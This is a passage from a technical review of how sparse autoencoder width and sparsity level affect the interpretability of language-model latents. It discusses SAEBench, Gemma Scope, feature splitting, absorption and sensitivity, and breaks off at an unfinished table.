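A true difference of 0.02 between two widths could easily disappear in that much noise.

A second test in the same paper did show a trend. It uses Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that describes a latent by short token patterns instead of English sentences. Suppose a latent is active on the last word of "The committee met on 5 March 2019". N2G drops words from the front as long as the latent keeps at least half its original activation, which might leave "5 March 2019". It then replaces the remaining words with a padding token, one at a time. If the latent stays active without the "5", that position becomes a wildcard, and the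 pattern is "any word, then March 2019".

Gao and colleagues used up to 16 randomly chosen activations of each latent to build patterns that predict when it is active. They used another 16 to measure recall, the share of activations that the patterns predict, and also measured precision, the share of predictions on which the latent is active. The average latent was generally easier to explain in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. An exception was a dictionary with 2,048 latents and 512 active per token, which scored well because many of its latents are active so often that almost any pattern fits them.

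N2G can only express simple patterns. It can describe a latent for one fixed phrase well, but it would fail on a latent for legal disputes in general, even if any reader could see what that latent meant. The trend may therefore partly reflect wider dictionaries containing more latents for fixed phrases, which would raise N2G scores whether or not people found the latents easier to understand.

The researchers also tested the patterns on whole dictionaries. They replaced all the latents' true strengths with the strengths that the patterns predicted, decoded them, and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on the result. GPT-2 small predicted text better when the patterns came from a wider or sparser dictionary. The patterns for these dictionaries therefore captured more of what the model uses, as well as fitting the average latent better.

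### SAEBench's comparison from 4,000 to 65,000 latents

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for SAEBench, with these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma-2-2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M (layer 8) |
| Site | Residual stream |
| Width | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents |
| Encoder | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka BatchTopK, and P-annealing (a variant with a different training loss) |
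| Target L0 | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 |
| Training | 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Interpretability test | Detection accuracy, averaged over 1,000 random live latents per SAE |
| Texts for the test | Passages of 128 tokens, from a sample of 2 million tokens |

Interpretability is one of eight metrics in the benchmark. The others cover reconstruction and how well the latents isolate known concepts.

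For Gemma-2-2B, automated interpretability scores generally rose with all seven encoder types as width increased from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents. The scores are averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Reconstruction also improved with width, but most encoder types got worse at isolating concepts, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is due to feature splitting.

The paper shows the gain in interpretability only in charts and gives no figure for its size. Each latent gets 14 yes-or-no questions, so a rise of one percentage point in the average score means one more correct answer for every seven latents. A sample of 1,000 latents per SAE is enough to detect quite small differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between two SAEs is about 1.3 points.

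Training all the dictionaries on the same amount of data probably put the wider ones at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens a TopK dictionary needs before its loss stops improving grows roughly as the 0.6th power of its width. By this rule, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about five times as many tokens ($16^{0.6} \approx 5.3$), but SAEBench's widest and narrowest dictionaries were all trained on 500 million. The effect on the scores may have been small, since Karvonen and colleagues tested 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs during training and found that, on many metrics, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. Either way, undertraining is unlikely to explain why the wider dictionaries scored higher.

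A later benchmark, *CE-Bench* (2025), compared 15 JumpReLU SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and, like SAEBench, gave wider SAEs consistently higher predicted interpretability. The two benchmarks use different scoring methods, so it is less likely that the trend results from how one benchmark scores interpretability. But CE-Bench used the same language model, layer and widths as SAEBench, so it doesn't show that the trend holds elsewhere.

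### Gemma Scope and dictionaries of a million latents

Training a dictionary with a million latents is expensive, so most researchers who study large dictionaries use ones that companies have released. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0 values. Together, the 400 have more than 30 million latents, about as many as Anthropic's largest single dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

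The suite covers some widths much more fully than others, and the training data also varies with width. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the residual-stream SAEs are as follows:

| Width | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | All | 4 billion |
| 33,000 and 65,000 | 20 | 8 billion |
| 131,000 | All | 8 billion |
| 262,000 and 524,000 | 20 | 8 billion |
| 1 million | 9, 20 and 31 | 16 billion |

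Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, at three layers each of the 2B and 9B models. Automated interpretability scores improved consistently with width in both models. This extends the trend from their own SAEs to dictionaries 16 times as wide and to a larger language model. They again report the results in charts, plotting the scores against L0 so that readers can compare widths at similar sparsity.

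This comparison is less controlled than the one with SAEBench's own SAEs because the million-latent dictionaries had four times as much training data as the 16,000-latent ones, which could explain some of the improvement. But the widest dictionaries may still have been less fully trained than the narrower ones, since by the rule from GPT-2 small, a dictionary 64 times as wide needs about 12 times as many tokens. Both effects are probably small if scores level off as early as they did in SAEBench's own training runs, although those runs tracked only 16,000-latent dictionaries.

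*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al.) reproduces human interpretability ratings from the JumpReLU paper. Raters in that study compared encoder types, and every SAE had 131,000 latents, so the ratings can't be used to assess the effect of width.

### Rare latents and the detection test

Wider dictionaries could score higher on SAEBench's test even if their latents were no easier to understand. At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary shares the same number of activations among more latents, so each latent is active less often. With $M$ latents, the average latent is active on this share of tokens:

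$$\frac{L_0}{M}$$

The next table applies the formula to an L0 of 80. Its last column gives the average number of activations per latent in a sample of 2 million tokens, the amount SAEBench uses.

| Width | Share of tokens | Activations in 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.95% | 39,000 |
| 16,384 | 0.49% | 9,800 |
| 65,536 | 0.12% | 2,400 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.008% | 150 |

Rare latents have an advantage in a detection test whose inactive texts are chosen at random. Suppose two latents each have a description that fits ten times as many texts as activate the latent. The first latent is active in 2% of texts, so its description fits 20%. On average, about 1.8 of the ten random texts in the test fit the description although the latent is off, and the judge gets them wrong. This lowers the score by 13 percentage points. The second latent is active in 0.1% of texts, so its description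 fits 1%. On average, only 0.09 of the ten random texts are misleading, which lowers the score by less than one point. The second latent therefore scores about 12 points higher, although its description is just as inaccurate.

Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that broad explanations can score well on tests that mostly check recall, and that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. The N2G results are some evidence that the trend isn't only a product of easy test texts, since N2G also measures precision by checking whether a latent is active where N2G's patterns predict. But those results come from a small model and cover only simple token patterns.

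The scores of wide dictionaries may also be biased, because automated tests leave out latents with too few activating texts, and wide dictionaries have more of these. The 150 activations in the table are an average, and the typical latent has fewer because some latents are active very often. The scores of wide dictionaries are too high if the omitted latents are harder to understand than the rest, and too low if they are easier.

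Even a real rise in average scores wouldn't show how much the share of interpretable latents had changed, since an average can rise without any latent crossing the threshold for being counted as interpretable.

### A matched series from 16,000 to 524,000 latents

Researchers could use a set of SAEs in Gemma Scope to measure the rate directly. Lieberum and colleagues trained these SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used six widths, doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, with the same set of sparsity coefficients at each width. The million-latent SAEs are not part of this series because the team trained them with a different range of coefficients.

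The encoder, layer, language model and coefficient are therefore the same at every width. In one set for Gemma 2 9B, with a coefficient of 0.0006, L0 is also close to 50 throughout. The narrowest SAEs, with 16,000 latents, are not fully comparable because they were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion. Starting the comparison at 33,000 latents avoids this problem and still covers a sixteenfold range.

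Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs in the series reconstructed the activations better at a given L0. For the SAEs with an L0 near 50, they also counted how often each latent was active in 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. Most latents were active less often in wider SAEs. The average latent is active on about one token in 330 in the narrowest of these dictionaries and one in 10,500 in the widest. The wider SAEs still had a cluster of latents that were active extremely often.

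The paper gives no interpretability scores for the series, but anyone can produce them because the weights are public. Rating 740 random latents per width would give a five-point margin of error for each width and take 4,440 ratings across all six. To remove the advantage of rare latents, researchers could replace the random inactive texts with ones that fit the latent's description.

Researchers could also use the series to follow particular meanings from one width to the next. For example, they could take latents that fail the test in the 33,000-latent dictionary, find the latents with the most similar directions in the wider dictionaries, and check whether those pass. A wider dictionary could have a higher pass rate because unclear latents split into clear ones or because it adds new, clear latents, and an average score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

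Comparable work on newer models is becoming easier. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google released Gemma Scope 2, its successor suite, in 2025. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Dictionaries with 16 and 34 million latents

In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared random latents with neurons, but did not compare dictionary widths. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also inspected a random sample of 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

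The paper's text doesn't specify which dictionary the 100 latents came from. A related check on whether latents simply copy individual neurons used the 1M dictionary. For 82% of the latents in that check, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The random-sample test may also have used the 1M dictionary, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for the three sizes, so it doesn't show how the share of interpretable latents changes between 1 million and 34 million latents.

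Templeton and colleagues report that larger dictionaries reached a lower training loss, and that dictionaries with a low loss tend to have interpretable latents. This suggests that width helps interpretability. But they call the loss only a proxy, and when they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, their proxy metrics improved while the latents became less interpretable.

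OpenAI's largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, leaves the same gap. Gao and colleagues compared how well it and dictionaries of about 128,000 and 1 million latents recover known concepts. They used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review, and searched the whole dictionary for the single latent that best predicts the answer to each task. A wide dictionary could do well on this test with 61 excellent latents even if the rest of its 16 million were meaningless, so the test doesn't measure the share of latents that are interpretable.

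Gao and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to train the 16-million-latent dictionary until its loss stopped improving, so they left it out of their series of fully trained dictionaries. A lower interpretability score could therefore have come from its width or from its shorter training.

Their informal impression was that most latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries were interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. They were less satisfied with the GPT-4 results, where they say a large fraction of random activations are "not yet adequately monosemantic". They think that more latents and more training could help. But GPT-4 is a far larger model than GPT-2 small, so we can learn little from comparing them about the effect of dictionary size alone.

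### Coverage of concepts

Larger dictionaries have latents for more concepts. Templeton and colleagues measured this by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the concept. Coverage increased with width but was incomplete even in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in that dictionary.

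Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. The researchers looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which has about 12 million live latents, that is slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

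Some of these additions cover new subjects rather than finer versions of old ones. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries contain a group of latents about earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues found no counterpart in the corresponding part of the 1M dictionary, where none of the nearest latents seemed related.

Coverage is a good reason to want a wide dictionary, but it doesn't measure the share of latents that are interpretable. Coverage tests look for a latent that matches a given concept, so they miss latents that match none. A dictionary with 12 million live latents would contain more interpretable ones at a rate of 10% (1.2 million) than a dictionary with 1 million would at 70% (700,000).

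### Results by width

The table separates tests of random latents at several widths from tests that measured something else.

| Study | Widths | Sample | Test | Result as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random or average latents at several widths** | | | | |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | Several small sizes | Average per dictionary | Automated score | Similar scores |
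| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Several | 400 random latents per dictionary | Automated explanation score | No clear trend |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Several | Average latent, up to 16 activations to build patterns and 16 to test recall | N2G precision and recall | Generally better |
| Karvonen and colleagues, own SAEs | 4,000 to 65,000 | 1,000 live latents per SAE | Detection score | Generally higher |
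| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma Scope SAEs | 16,000 to 1 million | 1,000 live latents per SAE | Detection score | Consistently higher, with unequal training data |
| **Other evidence** | | | | |
| *CE-Bench* | 4,000 to 65,000 | 15 SAEs | Predicted interpretability | Higher |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 16,000 to 524,000 | Matched series | Reconstruction and activation frequency | Better reconstruction, rarer latents; human ratings only at 131,000 |
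| Templeton and colleagues | Dictionary not named | 100 random latents and 100 neurons | Prediction of activations from a description | No comparison by width |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1, 4 and 34 million | 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories | Presence of a matching latent | Rarer concepts covered |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million | Best latent for each of 61 tasks | Prediction of known concepts | No test of random latents |

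## Why width can change interpretability

Automated scores rise with width, possibly because a wider dictionary has room for narrower concepts, which are easier to describe and recognise than broad ones. For example, a few words are enough to describe a latent for the island of Alcatraz, and a reader can tell at once whether a text mentions the island. If most of the latents added with extra width are this narrow, the share of interpretable latents should rise.

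Both steps of this argument are open to doubt. The added latents may be active less often without representing narrower concepts, and narrow latents may score well only because the tests are easy for them. Extra width also makes a latent with a clear meaning more likely to be inactive on some texts with that meaning.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent in a narrower one. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in their 1M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet becomes two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The new latents have directions close to the original one and related but more specific meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34M dictionary are latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio.

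Splitting a latent into more specific ones helps an SAE reconstruct activations. With a single San Francisco latent, the SAE adds the same direction whether a text is about Alcatraz or the Presidio, so the difference between the two texts' activations remains as error unless other latents capture it. With a latent for each place, the SAE can reconstruct both more closely and still use only one latent per text.

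A test in SAEBench gives some indirect evidence of how common splitting is, which one example can't show. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier also learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and measured how well the classifier did on balanced texts. With most encoders, switching off these latents helped less in wider dictionaries, as one would expect if gender were spread over more latents. The pattern was the same when they switched off more or fewer latents. They suspect either splitting or absorption, but the test can't be used to distinguish between them.

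Not all of the extra width goes into splitting. The earthquake latents in the larger Claude dictionaries, for example, cover a new subject.

### How common a concept must be

Splitting and new subjects both give a dictionary latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below one over the number of live latents. This threshold is about one mention in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the 4M dictionary and one in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. A city mentioned once in 8 million tokens would therefore probably have its own latent only in the 34M dictionary. That dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but its threshold is only about eleven times lower because nearly two thirds of its latents are dead.

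The three dictionaries follow almost the same curve when frequency is multiplied by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is roughly $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE covered concepts from most to least frequent, the frequency of the rarest concept it covered would be inversely proportional to the number of latents.

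This is good evidence that wider dictionaries have latents for rarer named things. It covers only concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, because the researchers measured frequency by searching for the word. Even then, some matches were wrong, such as uses of "lead" that didn't refer to the element. The same pattern may not hold for a concept such as sarcasm, which is often present in text that doesn't contain the word. Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs were also trained on similar text, so when a rare concept lacks a latent, the researchers can't tell whether it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training data or in the language model's.

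### Rarer activation

Most latents are also active less often in wider dictionaries, as Lieberum and colleagues showed with histograms for their matched series from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The histograms don't show where the rare latents come from. Splitting turns one common latent into several rarer ones, but a wider dictionary could also keep the common latents and add new ones for rare concepts. A rare latent also doesn't necessarily have a narrow meaning, since a latent for mammals becomes rarer if it stops being active on half of all mammals.

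L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, so it limits the size of the cluster of extremely frequent latents that remained at every width. With an L0 of 50, at most 500 latents can be active on more than 10% of tokens. That limit is 3% of the narrowest dictionary in the series and 0.1% of the widest. If these latents are hard to interpret, their smaller share of a wider dictionary could raise the interpretable share of a random sample by up to three percentage points, even if no other latent became clearer.

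The same latents matter more to someone reading a text token by token. If ten latents were each active on half of all tokens, they would account for five of the 50 active latents on an average token, regardless of dictionary width.

### Are narrow latents easier to describe?

Some evidence suggests that less frequent latents are easier to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a protein-model study, reports more success with a less frequent band of latents than with a high-frequency one, though the two samples came from separate experiments. Its odd-one-out test uses no descriptions, so a vague description can't have helped the rarer latents.

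For language models, Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They give the quartiles of the scores as well as the median:

| | Detection: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Fuzzing: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 131,000 latents | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random descriptions | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

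Based on the quartiles, a quarter of the latents in the narrower SAEs pass at a threshold of 0.79, compared with between a quarter and a half in the wider ones. At a threshold of 0.70, half pass in the narrower SAEs and between a half and three quarters pass in the wider ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Paulo and colleagues used 16,000-latent SAEs from two sites in the model and don't specify which site this row describes. Their SAEs for the residual stream score slightly higher than the others.

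Part of the gain could come from using random inactive texts, because a description that is too broad loses fewer points when the latent is rare, as the SAEBench example showed. As a rough estimate, suppose both dictionaries have an L0 of 40, test texts are 32 tokens long, and activations are spread evenly. The average latent is then active in about 7.5% of texts at the narrower width and 1% at the wider one. If every description fits twice as many texts as the latent is active in, the judge wrongly accepts about 8% of the inactive texts for the narrower dictionary and 1% for the wider one. Inactive texts are half the test, so the wider dictionary scores about 3.5 points higher, close to the four points in the table, even though its descriptions are no more accurate. Most latents are rarer than the average, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it may not be negligible.

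Narrow latents can also be harder to describe correctly. A single San Francisco latent is easy to describe, but the eleven latents that replace it need descriptions that distinguish them. Templeton and colleagues warn that many latents may represent something more specific than people can see in the texts that activate them. Suppose a judge described all eleven as "San Francisco". If the inactive texts were chosen at random, few would mention the city, so every latent would get a high score. If they were texts that activate the other ten latents, the judge would answer "yes" to every text and score 50%.

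This is why Paulo and colleagues suggested such a test. Most latents in their SAEs are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text rarely contains even the word that activates the latent. Random texts therefore can't show whether the latent responds to that word everywhere or only in a particular context. Paulo and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. The odd-one-out test for language models has a similar weakness, because Paulo and Belrose drew intruders from texts that activate other latents without matching their topics.

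The N2G results suggest that some of the gain might remain under harder tests. But none of these studies compares widths using inactive texts from similar latents, so the claim that easy controls inflate the trend is an inference.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption makes wider dictionaries less reliable even when their latents look interpretable. It can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The word "pig" should activate both a pig latent and a mammal latent, but an SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the mammal information in the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off.

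A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let $m$ be the direction for mammals and $p$ the direction for whatever sets pigs apart, both of length one and perpendicular. The activation vector is $m + p$ on "pig" and, ignoring what sets other animals apart, $m$ on other mammals. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the mammal latent | $m$ | $m$ |
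| Direction of the pig latent | $p$ | $(m + p)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on other mammals | mammal | mammal |
| Active on "pig" | mammal and pig | pig |
| Sum of strengths on "pig" | 2 | 1.41 |

The encoder can produce the second pattern by computing the mammal latent's strength along $m - p$, which gives 0 on pigs and 1 on other mammals. Absorption lowers both the number of active latents and the sum of their strengths, so a sparsity penalty on either one favors it. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees a slot for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

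Absorption can leave a general latent with arbitrary gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for tokens that start with S, which might be active on 95% of them with no obvious rule for which 5% it misses. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a latent for the token "lion" may stop a latent for words that start with L from activating.

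SAEBench measures absorption on this spelling task, for every letter of the alphabet. Researchers first train a simple classifier on the language model's activations to find the direction that represents "starts with S". They then identify the main latents for S. If splitting has divided the letter among several latents, the method includes all those that clearly improve the prediction, so that it doesn't mistake splitting for absorption. On each test token where the main latents fall short, the score is

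$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is the main latents' contribution along the S direction and $A$ is the contribution of other latents. If a latent for "sand" contributes 0.6 on that word and the main S latents 0.2, the score is 75%. This allows for partial absorption, in which the general latent is still on but too weak. With the default settings, any other active latent that points even slightly along the S direction can count towards $A$, so the score may include some accidental overlap.

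Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and absorption increased with width for every encoder type. The increase was only slight in Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary is trained to work without the rest. The Gemma Scope SAEs also had more absorption at larger widths, up to a million latents. The paper shows these results in charts but doesn't give the size of the increase.

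This mechanism plausibly explains the trend. A pig latent can stop the mammal latent from firing on pigs, but only if the dictionary is wide enough to include one. Wider dictionaries have room for latents for less common words, and each of these can stop a more general latent from firing on its word.

These measurements don't show how many latents absorption affects. Spelling provides only 26 concepts, and a random sample from a wide dictionary would contain few latents as general as "starts with S". Absorption could therefore seriously damage the general latents that a researcher most wants to use while having little effect on the share of interpretable latents in the whole dictionary.

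### Clear descriptions and missed cases

A latent that doesn't activate on some examples of its concept can be as easy to describe as one that activates on all of them. The judge writes its description from texts that activate the latent. If a latent activates on mentions of every mammal except pigs, the description "mammals" fits all of these texts, and the judge can't tell from them that pigs are missing.

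The scoring step rarely reveals the gap either, because the randomly chosen inactive texts are seldom about pigs. An automated score can therefore rise with width while absorption gets worse, and SAEBench finds both trends.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* directly tests whether automated interpretability scores can identify unreliable latents. The experiment added an adjective to a prompt about a noun and compared the latents that switched off with those that stayed on. At four depths in the model, both groups had similar scores, often within each other's error bars, so the scores were of little use for predicting which latents would switch off.

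Sensitivity, the share of suitable texts on which a latent is active, measures these failures directly. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, both in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 to a million latents and L0 values from 20 to 200, and across seven types of smaller SAE. In the million-latent SAE they studied most closely, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretability score was only 0.24.

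The decline could come from absorption or from latents becoming narrower in ways readers don't notice. For example, if a latent is active only on a certain kind of text about San Francisco, a language model that sees 15 examples may write new texts about the city in general, and human raters may judge that these fit the latent just as well. Whether the cause is absorption or narrowing, people would expect the latent to be active on texts where it is off.

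Rarity alone doesn't seem to cause low sensitivity. Within the million-latent SAE, the correlation between sensitivity and activation frequency was just −0.06, although this figure excludes the rarest latents, which had too few activating texts to test.

A later experiment found almost no effect of width. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $K$, using three training runs for each. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For the less frequent latents, the averages were:

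| Width | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 57.5% |
| 6,144 | 58.9% |
| 12,288 | 57.0% |

Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average from 64.5% to 49.7%. Sensitivity also fell when Huang and colleagues increased width and $K$ together. Without the full set of combinations, they could have attributed the decline to width.

This doesn't refute the result from Gemma Scope. The widest dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment has 12,288 latents, fewer than the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE. The "rare" latents in that experiment are active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, whereas the average latent in even the narrowest dictionary of the matched Gemma Scope series is active on about 0.3%. Huang and colleagues exclude rarer latents from these averages, so their experiment provides little evidence about the kind of latent that makes up most of a very wide dictionary.

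### Latents that combine several concepts

Some latents have a clear description but can be broken down into simpler ones. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a latent for New York City can still represent it, for example by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A wider dictionary might have a single New York City latent whose direction is roughly the sum of those two. That latent would be easy to describe, and the dictionary would need one active latent instead of two whenever the text mentioned the city.

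Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the pressure for sparsity leads wide SAEs to learn such frequent combinations, at least partly in place of new concepts. They cite toy-model experiments in which SAEs did this, but say it is unclear whether learning combinations makes the latents more or less useful.

Meta-SAEs provide evidence from real language models that some latents are combinations. A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether each direction is a sum of a few simpler ones. In 2024 work cited by Karvonen and colleagues, Bart Bussmann and others found that a single direction can break up into several parts. The claim that wider dictionaries contain a larger share of these combinations is an inference from the pressure for sparsity.

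A latent for a combination of concepts, such as "New York City", would pass an interpretability test because its meaning is clear. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. A thousand basic concepts form 499,500 pairs, and a wide dictionary could fill up with the common pairs. Its share of interpretable latents would be high, but it might contain few basic concepts that a narrower dictionary lacked.

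## Sparsity level and interpretability

Widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 makes its latents fire less often on average, and so does lowering L0 at a fixed width. Automated interpretability scores usually improve in both cases. But SAEs with a higher L0 do better on several tests of whether they separate concepts, and experiments on artificial data show that an SAE with too few active latents learns directions that mix several features.

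### The case for fewer active latents

Suppose a latent responds strongly to texts about dogs and weakly to texts about wolves, fur coats and long walks. A TopK SAE with $K = 20$ keeps the latent active only on tokens where it is among the 20 strongest, and these are mostly in texts about dogs. With $K = 200$, it is also active in many of the other texts, where it makes a small correction to the reconstruction. The description "dogs" covers nearly all the activations at $K = 20$ but misses many at $K = 200$. Weak activations are also harder for people to interpret, as Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test showed.

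This argument assumes that the latent's direction is the same at both values of $K$. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each L0, and an SAE that can use only a few latents per token may learn different directions. A low L0 could then remove weak activations and still give a worse dictionary.

### Interpretability scores by L0

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports the share of interpretable latents at five sparsity levels. The study trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on one layer of Qwen3-8B. A judge model wrote a description of each latent from its strongest activations, then predicted which other tokens activate it. A latent counted as interpretable if at least half the predictions were right.

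The researchers tested 200 latents per SAE, for both a standard encoder and a new "cosine" encoder that depends less on the length of the activation vector. They also measured how accurately the best single latent identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text, and averaged this accuracy over eight datasets.

| $K$ | Interpretable, standard | Interpretable, cosine | Best single latent, standard | Best single latent, cosine |
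|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 44.0% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| 40 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| 80 | 35.0% | 30.0% | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| 160 | 18.0% | 21.5% | 69.3% | 78.8% |

The interpretable share falls by 35 percentage points with the standard encoder and 28 with the cosine encoder. The margin of error for a difference between two of these SAEs is at most 10 points, so chance can't explain the overall decline. The sample is too small to show whether $K = 40$ and $K = 80$ differ.

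For both encoders, the best single latents are least accurate at $K = 10$, where random latents are easiest to describe, and most accurate at $K = 80$. A researcher looking for a latent that matches a particular concept would therefore choose a higher $K$ than a researcher who wants most latents to be interpretable.

These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as in the paper's main experiment. The percentages also depend heavily on the test. In the main experiment, 20% of the standard SAE's latents passed at $K = 80$. In another experiment, on SAEs with a different training setup, Naihin and Stambler had a judge rate latents from 1 to 5, and 82% scored the 4 or 5 needed to pass. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the share of interpretable latents at any one L0.

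Other studies report average scores, and these mostly show the same trend:

- In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 100 latents per SAE on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for TopK fell from over 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to around 3.7 at 72. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for this difference is almost 0.3, so the decline is only just distinguishable from noise.
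- Karvonen and colleagues examined SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 1,000 and concluded that a lower L0 often helps interpretability. They show the scores in charts and don't give figures for particular L0 values.
- *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* applies the SAEBench test to 90 SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on three language models. Scores were highest at low L0, particularly for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, and declined gradually as L0 rose from about 50 to 820. These results are also in charts.
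- Early experiments for *CE-Bench* consistently showed lower interpretability in SAEs with a higher value on its sparsity measure, which appears to be L0. The benchmark then builds this into its final score by subtracting a penalty proportional to that measure, so the final scores can't serve as independent evidence for the trend.

The test itself may cause part of the trend in detection scores. In a dictionary with 65,536 latents, the average latent is active on 0.03% of tokens at an L0 of 20 and on 1% at an L0 of 640, a 32-fold difference. The difference between SAEBench's narrowest and widest dictionaries at a fixed L0 is 16-fold. Latents in a sparse SAE are active less often, so they have the same advantage in the test as latents in a wide dictionary.

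A high L0 also means that more of the random texts activate the latent. In the 90-SAE study, which uses 21-token texts, about 6% of random texts would activate the average latent at an L0 of 50, compared with 66% at 820, if activations were spread evenly and independently. The true shares are probably lower, because real activations cluster and the test ignores those below 1% of the latent's maximum. But at a high L0, the judge still has to predict many weak activations in the random texts, and it can do this only if the description covers them. The part of the decline caused by these weak activations reflects a real problem with the latents.

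Language models produced all of these scores by L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pooled their human ratings across three L0 levels and reported them only by encoder. Their automated scores also combine SAEs with very different L0 values. Splitting the human ratings by L0 would give 135 per level, enough to detect a drop of about 22 points, the size of the drop for both encoders between $K = 20$ and $K = 160$ in the Qwen SAEs.

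In the *Route Sparse Autoencoder* study, human annotators rated latents to check GPT-4o's judgement. They classified latents as low-level, high-level or unclear in almost the same proportions as GPT-4o, and most of their scores differed from GPT-4o's by less than two points. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but a one-point gap on a five-point scale is large compared with the 0.3-point decline between the two L0 values.

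### Tests that favour a higher L0

SAEBench's other tests measure whether an SAE preserves the model's activity and whether it keeps different concepts apart. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the test:

| Test | What a good SAE does | L0 with the best results |
|---|---|---|
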